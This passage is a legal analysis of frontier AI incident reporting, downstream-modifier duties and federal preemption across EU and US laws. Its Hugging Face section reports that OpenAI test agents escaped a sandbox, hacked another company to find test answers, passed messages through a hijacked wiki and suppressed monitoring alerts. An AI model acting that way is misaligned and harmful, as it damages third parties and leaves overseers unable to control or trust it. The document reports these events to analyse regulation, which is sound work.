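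The EU Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems (2025). The Act lists the harms in the table but has no separate entry for cybersecurity breaches. The Code added that category, which includes cyberattacks and theft of weights. A company might therefore have to report a cyberattack that did no serious damage only if it signed the Code.

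European law also covers harm to individuals that the American laws do not cover. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that its chatbot coached people to kill themselves. If a European user died that way, the Code would require the company to report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report, because a harmful conversation isn't a loss of control in the ordinary sense and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

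Small frontier developers such as Company C also have to report incidents. If Company C failed to report one, the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty would apply, but SB 53's would not. Company B would have to report only in Europe.

### The Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages.

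The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, the AI platform, because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It published an account on July 16 and, according to The National (2026), reported the attack to law enforcement. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI didn't know its models were responsible until it saw that account. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

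It is less clear when governments found out. The FBI declined to tell The National whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the breach from a company blog. Commission officials gave a different account on July 31, the day after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests. They told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally before they become public" (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials didn't say how long before, so the notice could have come only a few hours ahead of a blog post, and a member of Parliament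 might still have read the blog first.

### Whether each law required a report

No court or regulator has publicly decided whether OpenAI had to report the breach, so the answers depend on how one reads the laws. The table assumes that both models exceeded the compute thresholds and that OpenAI learned of their role between July 16 and July 21. For each American law, it gives the date a report would have been due if the law had been in force and covered the breach.

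| Measure | Was a report required? | Due if OpenAI knew on July 16 | Due if OpenAI knew on July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, but lawyers disagree | July 21 | July 26 |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | July 31 | August 5 |
| New York and Illinois laws | No, not yet in effect; probably not even if they had been | July 19 | July 24 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, not law; yes if it had been | July 19 | July 24 |

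In California, three of the four categories clearly don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth covers deception, except in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI itself.

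The state would still have to show that the models deceived their developer, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarizes a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. They said the agents had turned an internal software distribution system into a shared message board, and rebuilt it within two days after OpenAI reset it. But Küsters concludes that concealment wasn't the main problem, because the agents apparently acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI's monitoring hadn't caught this. California probably required no report, though OpenAI could not have been certain of that in July.

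A later disclosure fits the deception category better. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened outside a test and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. The public can't check whether OpenAI did, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

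**New York and Illinois** would probably reach the same result as California, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states. But Gluck's paraphrase of the shared definition includes loss of control that causes loss of property, which California's reporting rule does not. If New York's text also includes it, Hugging Face's losses might be enough to require a report there.

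In the EU, the main objection to a reporting duty is that the models were in testing. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

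The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, answers that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. The Code requires a report if the provider's model was involved "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement is enough. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It also reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

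The Code goes further than the Act seems to. Its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the preamble includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the Act itself.

The argument based on Sol is the strongest of these because Sol is on the market, so an exemption for models that aren't is a poor fit. A breach by an unreleased model alone would be much harder to bring within the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

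If the Commission officials are right, OpenAI gave notice before July 21 and so met the five-day deadline whichever day it found out. It is unclear whether the notice qualified as a proper initial report. The Code requires seven items, including the chain of events and the company's response, and the officials said the two companies still had more to report.

The reporting question would have been simpler under the FRONTIER Act. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, and the bill doesn't require that anyone be hurt. Its exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category. The bill covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which might exclude a model that never left the laboratory, but this one had broken into another company's servers, and Sol was on sale.

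Anthropic's three cases would have been harder to classify even under that bill. According to Hardwareluxx, a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. Anthropic could have argued that it had set up a test incorrectly and had not lost control of a model.

### Incidents without measurable harm

Two other OpenAI cases in 2026 show how unclear the European threshold is. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose the filing date. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

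In the "RubyGems" case, by contrast, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

The wiki case also shows the limits of any deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI noticed the incident, which took two months. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership then knew of it for weeks before disclosing it publicly. A clear duty to report would have mattered most during those weeks.

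California's law also allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would too. The Code asks signatories to tell users and other companies about any direct reporting channels. These provisions could be important because Hugging Face and the researchers who found the wiki posts apparently noticed the activity before OpenAI's own monitoring detected it.

### California's lawsuit

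California's November 16 suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

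The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking over roughly two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK, it also describes other incidents, including one in June in which OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. The state argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

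OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" and says it is moving its tests to more isolated environments and putting stricter controls on agents.

The choice of claims is only weak evidence that SB 53 didn't require a report. The attorney general may have wanted to challenge the testing itself, which SB 53 regulates only through a company's own published framework.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 would have required a report only for incidents that hurt someone or met its test for deception. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition could have required a report for each incident within 72 hours.

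Eighty reports from one company would be a lot of work for a small regulator. The EU unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But California's definition seems too narrow for what the legislature wanted. In its findings, the legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks", and the definition probably missed one of the clearest public examples of such a risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

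### One accident, several reports

Suppose Company A learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, October 4, 2027, that one of its agents has escaped its control and wiped a Belgian hospital's records, and that the resulting delay in treatment injured a patient. The injury makes this a critical safety incident in all three states.

If patients are still in danger, the company must alert a suitable authority by Tuesday morning. If the damage counts as irreversible, the Code's deadline for critical infrastructure falls on Wednesday. The New York and Illinois reports are due on Thursday morning. A report to the Commerce Department would also be due then if the FRONTIER Act had passed with its July wording. California's report isn't due until October 19.

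California's longer deadline helps Company A little, because by then it will already have reported the incident to the AI Office, New York and Illinois. SB 53 could let it meet California's reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but Congress hasn't passed one.

The shortest deadline also limits how much the company knows when it first reports. In the Hugging Face case, the public account changed for months. ITPro reported in July that the breakout happened between July 11 and 13, while Hardwareluxx later dated the start of the attack to July 9. OpenAI's first announcement named at least two models. At Black Hat, its staff described a group of agents that shared methods of attack, and the complaint later put the number of agents at 700. A report filed by July 24 would probably have had the scale of the attack wrong.

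According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, a provider must report what it knows and record what is missing. Under the Code, the company then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires much less. Its report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the company may amend it later.

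A company's reports to different regulators have to agree, especially on when it found out about the incident. The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's start when the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California uses the word "discovering", which could support a later date than either. If Company A tells the AI Office that it became aware of its agent's involvement on Monday morning but tells New York that it had no reasonable belief until Wednesday, it will have to explain the difference.

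California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's Department of Financial Services may share them with other government bodies. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the July breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

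Consistent reports can still hurt the company that files them. OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta used it in announcing the suit. The Code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the preamble doesn't bind a Californian court, and SB 53 has no similar statement. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the first report short, when officials most need details.

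## What changes for companies that modify or deploy the model

Most companies that use a frontier model did not train it. A bank may run its customer chat on one through the developer's online service, while a software firm may download one and train it further on its own data. In Europe, a company that modifies a model this way can become legally responsible for the model itself. The American frontier laws bind developers and almost never their customers, so a customer there learns only what the developer publishes or agrees to tell it.

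### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when changing someone else's model makes a company its provider, so the European Commission set a test in its guidelines. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is

compute used for the modification > one third of the original model's training compute.

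Training a model with 67 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. A modifier's threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. Ordinary further training uses the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens matters, and the modifier would need more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. A bank that trained the model on 10 billion tokens of its own records would reach one five-hundredth of the threshold.

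A company that modifies a model but doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it has to use a substitute threshold. If the original model is in the top tier, the substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, the figure that could bring the retailer in the earlier example under the rules. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That is one-sixtieth of the true threshold for the 67-billion-parameter model, and training that model on about 83 billion tokens would reach it. The company may not know which substitute applies, although they differ by a factor of 100, because the Commission seems not to have published its list of top-tier models.

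A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own changes. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. A company based outside the EU also needs an authorized representative in the EU.

The burden is much heavier if the original model was in the top tier. The modified model is presumed to be in the top tier too, and the modifier takes on the full top-tier duties. The guidelines don't limit the modifier's risk assessment to the modification, and such a limit would make little sense because nobody can test fine-tuning separately from the model it changed.

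The European Commission expects few companies to end up in this position. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service may not count as the modifier, because the developer keeps the weights and the guidelines treat control of them as an important factor.

The rule's weakness is that compute measures how much training a modifier did, not its purpose. Teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, yet it could raise the risk far more than lengthy training on legal documents. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the company that removed the refusals as a provider. But the company would have had little warning, and the guidelines give no example of a small modification that makes the modifier a provider.

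### Changes below the threshold

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a smaller modification. The law firm infers that the original provider is, even if it wasn't involved in the change. This is awkward because fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks, and the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider anything.

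Orrick therefore advises providers to put the missing duties in their licenses. A license could require customers to report their modifications and allow audits, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, and make the customer pay if its breach leads to a fine. A customer that accepts these terms should at least ask for the original training compute in return, because it can't apply the one-third rule properly without that number.

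It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together. A company that adds 10% of the original compute four times has added 40% in total. Orrick recommends tracking the running total, which is sensible because the Commission adds up a provider's own training over the model's whole life.

Drawing on the Commission's general handbook on product rules, Orrick warns that a company that markets a modified model under its own name may become its provider, however small the change. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a company that lightly fine-tunes a model, builds it into a customer chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. In CMS's view, that company is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system but has no additional duties for the model.

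The two views are compatible if what matters is whether the company put its name on the chatbot or on the model. A firm that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells access to it as its own takes the greater risk, though it could argue that the guidelines make a modifier a provider "only if" the change is significant.

### When the maker has excluded Europe

A company can also become a provider without training anything. An American laboratory might license a top-tier model to a Toronto software firm that builds it into an accounting product and sells the product in Germany. Under the guidelines, that sale puts the model on the EU market and makes the laboratory its provider, even if the laboratory has never dealt with a European customer.

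The laboratory can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", which includes ruling out the model's use in products meant for Europe. If the Toronto firm sells there anyway, it becomes the provider.

The firm is then worse off than a modifier. The guidelines limit a modifier's paperwork to the modification but mention no such limit for a company in the firm's position. The firm would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and summarize training data it has never seen, and it would probably also breach its license. For a top-tier model, a clear exclusion effectively bans European products built with the model.

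Partial exclusions are harder to classify. A license might deny rights to companies based in the EU but let European consumers use products that others build with the model. That license doesn't clearly exclude the EU market, so the model's maker would probably remain the provider. A maker might also exclude Europe in its license but leave the weights on a public site where Europeans can download them. The Commission normally treats uploading a model for direct download in the EU as placing it on the market. The maker could reply that it gave nobody in the EU permission to use the files, and the guidelines don't settle which view is correct.

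### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for officials, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, because published weights reveal little about either.

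None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The maker of an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations therefore has the same duties as the maker of a closed one, unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. It must also give documentation to companies that build on the model. A company that builds on a small open model has to rely on what the maker chose to publish.

Many models that people call open don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a license fails if it bans commercial use or requires a separate purchased license above a certain number of monthly users. Proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. A license that excludes Europeans almost certainly fails, because it denies them all four rights. If a maker relied on such an exclusion but couldn't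 convince the Commission that it had kept the model out of Europe, it would owe the full documentation.

The reporting duties and audit rights that Orrick suggests putting in contracts cause a similar problem. They may be too restrictive for a free and open-source license, so the maker of a small open model may have to choose between keeping the exemption and knowing what others do with its model.

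California has no matching exemption. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it. Posting weights online counts as deployment, so a frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it posts them. SB 53 places no duties on people who only download and use the weights.

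### American law stops at the developer

In SB 53, "deploy" refers to the developer's release of a frontier model. A bank that runs its customer chat on the model is only the "third party" that receives it, although in ordinary speech the bank is deploying it too. New York's definitions are the same, and Illinois's follow them closely. Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a bank in Chicago shouldn't face a separate city rule.

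The bank probably does not face penalties under the ownership statement rule in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act allows penalties if "any person" deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement on file. Read alone, that could include the bank, but the act requires the statement only from large frontier developers. The bank could still lose its service, because a developer without a current statement may not operate its model in New York.

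The state laws also leave gaps when another company modifies or buys a model. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version, but not when a customer modifies the model. The customer doesn't have to publish one either, unless its own training makes it a frontier developer. A company that buys a finished model outright hasn't "trained, or initiated the training of" it, so on a literal reading it could sell the model without publishing anything.

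New York's law gives a customer no right to sue under it if something goes wrong. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and the developer may well blame the company that was using the model.

### What customers have to get by contract

Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expected the law to affect most businesses through "vendor diligence", the checks a customer makes on its suppliers. The table compares what a customer gets under the frontier rules with what it would have to negotiate.

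| What the customer needs | Supplier covered by the EU's top tier | Supplier covered only by the state laws | What a contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Information on design, limits and integration, for companies that build the model into a system | Public transparency report, with risk summaries only from large developers | Test results relevant to the customer's own use |
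| Notice of changes | Documentation kept up to date | New report by the release of a substantially modified version | Advance notice, and time on the old version |
| Notice of incidents | Report goes to the AI Office | Report goes to state officials | Notice to the customer |

Change notices matter most to customers that test a model before relying on it. A hospital that has spent two months checking a model's summaries of patient records needs to know before the developer replaces the model. A transparency report published on release day comes too late. The developer also decides which changes are substantial enough to need a report.

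Incident notices are the larger gap. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests, and New York won't publish its first anonymized summary until 2028. A developer could report a serious incident to three governments while its customers kept using the model without knowing about it. Copying SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident into a contract wouldn't help much, because that definition probably excludes even the Hugging Face breach. The customer needs its own definition, covering at least security breaches and any loss of control over the model it uses.

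When a supplier is covered in only one place, its customers elsewhere may get less information. Company B, the small laboratory with a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, is in the top tier in Europe but outside every American frontier law. Its customers in Ohio will find no Californian framework or transparency report, and its full safety file goes to officials in Brussels. Company B must prepare an information pack for companies that build on its model, but it isn't clear that it owes the pack to a firm that sells nothing in Europe. The Ohio customer should ask anyway, since the pack already exists. Larger suppliers have set up channels for these requests, such as Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*.

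The opposite case is worse for the customer. If a laboratory as small as Company C excluded the EU from its market, its American transparency report would contain only basic facts such as languages and intended uses. A customer that then used the model in a product sold in the EU would become the model's provider, and would need detailed information about training and testing that the laboratory had no legal duty to supply.

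Large banks and hospital groups can negotiate these terms. A small firm that signs up online usually has to accept the developer's standard ones.

### Delayed and withheld releases

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) is the best evidence that regulation affects which models European companies can buy. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta's rate was the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

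GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. This is weak evidence about the Act's effects, because the rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Still, the findings suggest that companies are mostly wrong to blame the AI Act for these delays.

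The 11% probably overstates the effect on business customers. In the most prominent case, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could build on it as soon as American developers could. Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK, although they gave some specialized models only to selected organizations.

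GovAI inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, and a company explaining a delay has an interest in blaming regulators. The study's data also end before enforcement began in August, and they can't show how much a delay cost the businesses that were waiting. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access. The June export directive supports this, since it led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers at once.

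There is less evidence on licenses that exclude Europe. No one seems to have published a count of these licenses or of the products that companies abandoned because of them.

### Complaints about a supplier

European companies that build AI systems on another company's model have been able to complain formally to the European Commission since the summer. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them allege any breach of the model provider's duties, from missing documentation to inadequate risk assessment. They must give reasons and explain why they qualify to complain.

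A company that only uses a finished AI product can't use this channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers. A hospital that buys a ready-made assistant would have to persuade the assistant's maker to complain on its behalf.

Even qualified companies may hesitate to complain, because they can't do so anonymously and the supplier can see the file when it defends itself. A start-up whose whole product depends on one model would be identifying itself to the company that controls its prices and access. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that the Commission also keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it.

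A complaint may also lead only to technical discussions between the AI Office and the provider. The Office has relied mainly on such discussions and expects to use formal powers when they aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). Veeam sells data protection, so it has an interest in that warning, but the warning is sound for customers, because a company that complains successfully could lose access to the model it depends on until the provider fixes the problem.

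The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many complaints it has received. A low number would be hard to interpret, because satisfied customers and customers afraid of their supplier would both stay silent.

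## Ways of reconciling the rules

A company can reconcile many of these duties itself by writing its documents to meet the strictest rule on each point. Legislatures can go further by copying each other's laws or accepting each other's filings, and Congress can override state laws. A shared definition of which models count as frontier models would reconcile the most duties, but no government has proposed one in full.

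### One set of documents, written to the strictest rule

No law is strictest on everything, so the company has to choose rule by rule. Company A, the $20 billion laboratory that every law covers, would take its list of risks from Europe, most of its incident deadlines from New York and Illinois, its public documents from California and New York, and its audits from Illinois.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows roughly what the result could look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on the common elements of companies' existing safety policies. Anyone can reuse the text. It dates from August 2025, the month before California enacted SB 53, so a developer would still need to check it against California's ten subjects and the state's definition of catastrophic risk.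 METR also warns that the example may not fully follow the Code.

The large laboratories have combined the regimes less ambitiously. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both California's and the EU's rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their voluntary policies in separate documents, so a company's binding document may not be its strictest.

Other companies have written much less. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) describes xAI's Californian framework as bare-bones and cursory. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more under SB 53. So two frameworks may not be comparable even if both comply with the same statute.

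California's reports are public and the EU's go to officials, so even a company that wants a single document has to write for different readers. Company A would keep one master file and prepare a public version from it. It would avoid repeating most of the testing and drafting, but would still have to check the two versions against each other.

Writing to the strictest rule suits companies that every regime already covers. Company C, with $40 million in revenue, owes California only basic facts and incident reports. If it doesn't sell in Europe, this approach would have it pay for a European evaluation program it isn't required to run. Drafting also can't resolve a real contradiction, such as a European order to hand over a model's weights and an American order not to.

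### States copying one another

California's law was the template for New York and Illinois. New York's amendments of March 2026 brought the RAISE Act close to it, and Illinois followed in July. Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical". Copying works well for definitions, because a company that has classified its model under one of these laws has almost certainly classified it under all three.

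Each state has also added its own requirements, though. For example, New York requires an ownership statement, and Illinois requires yearly audits and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, its own filing of ownership and business information. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for later violations.

Utah's HB 286 would have continued the pattern, with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and its 15-day deadline for incident reports. It added a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration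 wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again next year.

Each new law of this kind would cost Company A fairly little. A lawyer would have to compare the texts, incident reports would go to one more recipient, and the company might pay another filing fee. Additions that require new work, such as a second state audit on a different schedule or to a different standard, would cost more.

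More states are likely to pass similar laws. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force of state lawmakers working on common AI policy. Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia has ordered a study of licensed private verifiers. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which may lead to bills that go beyond California's.

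Copied laws can still diverge. If California amends its text, New York's and Illinois's stay the same until their legislatures act, and regulators or courts in each state can interpret the same words differently. Copying also has not brought any of the three states closer to the EU, since none has adopted the EU's 10^25 threshold or added manipulation to its list of harms.

### Accepting another regime's filings

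SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal rule in place of California's, but only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is aimed at catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule meets California's reporting duty by complying with that rule, even if the rule doesn't require any reports to California. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

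Because the clause covers guidance, it can be used without action by Congress. The Commerce Department could publish a reporting standard for developers to follow, and California could designate it. There is no public sign that either has done so.

Deciding which rules are equivalent would take some judgment. The June draft of the Great American AI Act copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of an incident was broader than California's because it didn't require actual harm, but narrower because it left out cases where a model deceives its developer. California's office would have had to decide whether the extra reports made up for the missing ones. The FRONTIER Act's July text would be an easier case, since its definition of an incident is broader than California's and its deadline is shorter.

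The federal bill's July text would displace California's reporting rule altogether, so the recognition clause would have little effect. The clause would matter if a federal law let state rules stand, because Company A could then send one report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and have it count under California's rule too. The federal bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, though California's emergency office would have to get its copy from the state's attorney general.

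Extending this treatment to frameworks and transparency reports would require amending SB 53. The change would probably be worthwhile, since a state that accepted a federal framework would lose little if the federal minimum requirements were good.

No equivalent arrangement exists between the EU and the United States. SB 53's clause covers only federal rules, and the AI Act has no procedure for accepting a filing made to an American regulator. The closest federal proposal was a section of the June draft that, as Bullock describes it, told two federal agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on research and technical standards. That section did not provide for accepting compliance with another government's rules, and the FRONTIER Act has no similar section.

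Incident reports would be the easiest place for the two sides to start. Reports under the EU Code already cover more than California requires, so a company could send the European form to both governments. Deadlines would still be a problem, because the Code allows ten days to report a death and New York allows 72 hours for any critical safety incident. New York couldn't accept the European timetable without weakening its own rule.

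Regulators would find it harder to accept each other's safety documents. The AI Office now receives test results and sample outputs in confidence, and it would lose them if it accepted a Californian framework instead. If California accepted the European filing, the public would lose the document that SB 53 was written to give it.

### Federal preemption, from a moratorium to a floor

Congress can override state law, and Republicans have tried several times to use that power on AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters later proposed shortening it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would try to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation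 Ban*, 2025).

President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would interpret existing federal law as implicitly overriding some state AI laws.

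Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state statute. He is clearly right about the executive order, since only a court or Congress can cancel a state statute. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without preemption. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

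In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The bills that followed from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan instead offered federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would add a new official to write the rules.

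| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems | Ten years, later cut to five | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Frameworks, reports and outside audits |
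| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Similar duties, in tiers |
| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Not reported | Similar, with more incident reporting |

The June draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said it would also reach California's training-data law, AB 2013, and parts of SB 942, which covers watermarks on AI content. Bullock thinks courts would also have applied the draft to laws that regulate development indirectly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft might have displaced a chatbot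 law that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model.

The FRONTIER Act's July text covers a narrower range of subjects. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the bill covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections should also survive, because the areas the bill lists concern what a developer discloses or reports, not what its staff do. Those protections matter because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes. The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so it shouldn't block California's unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI.

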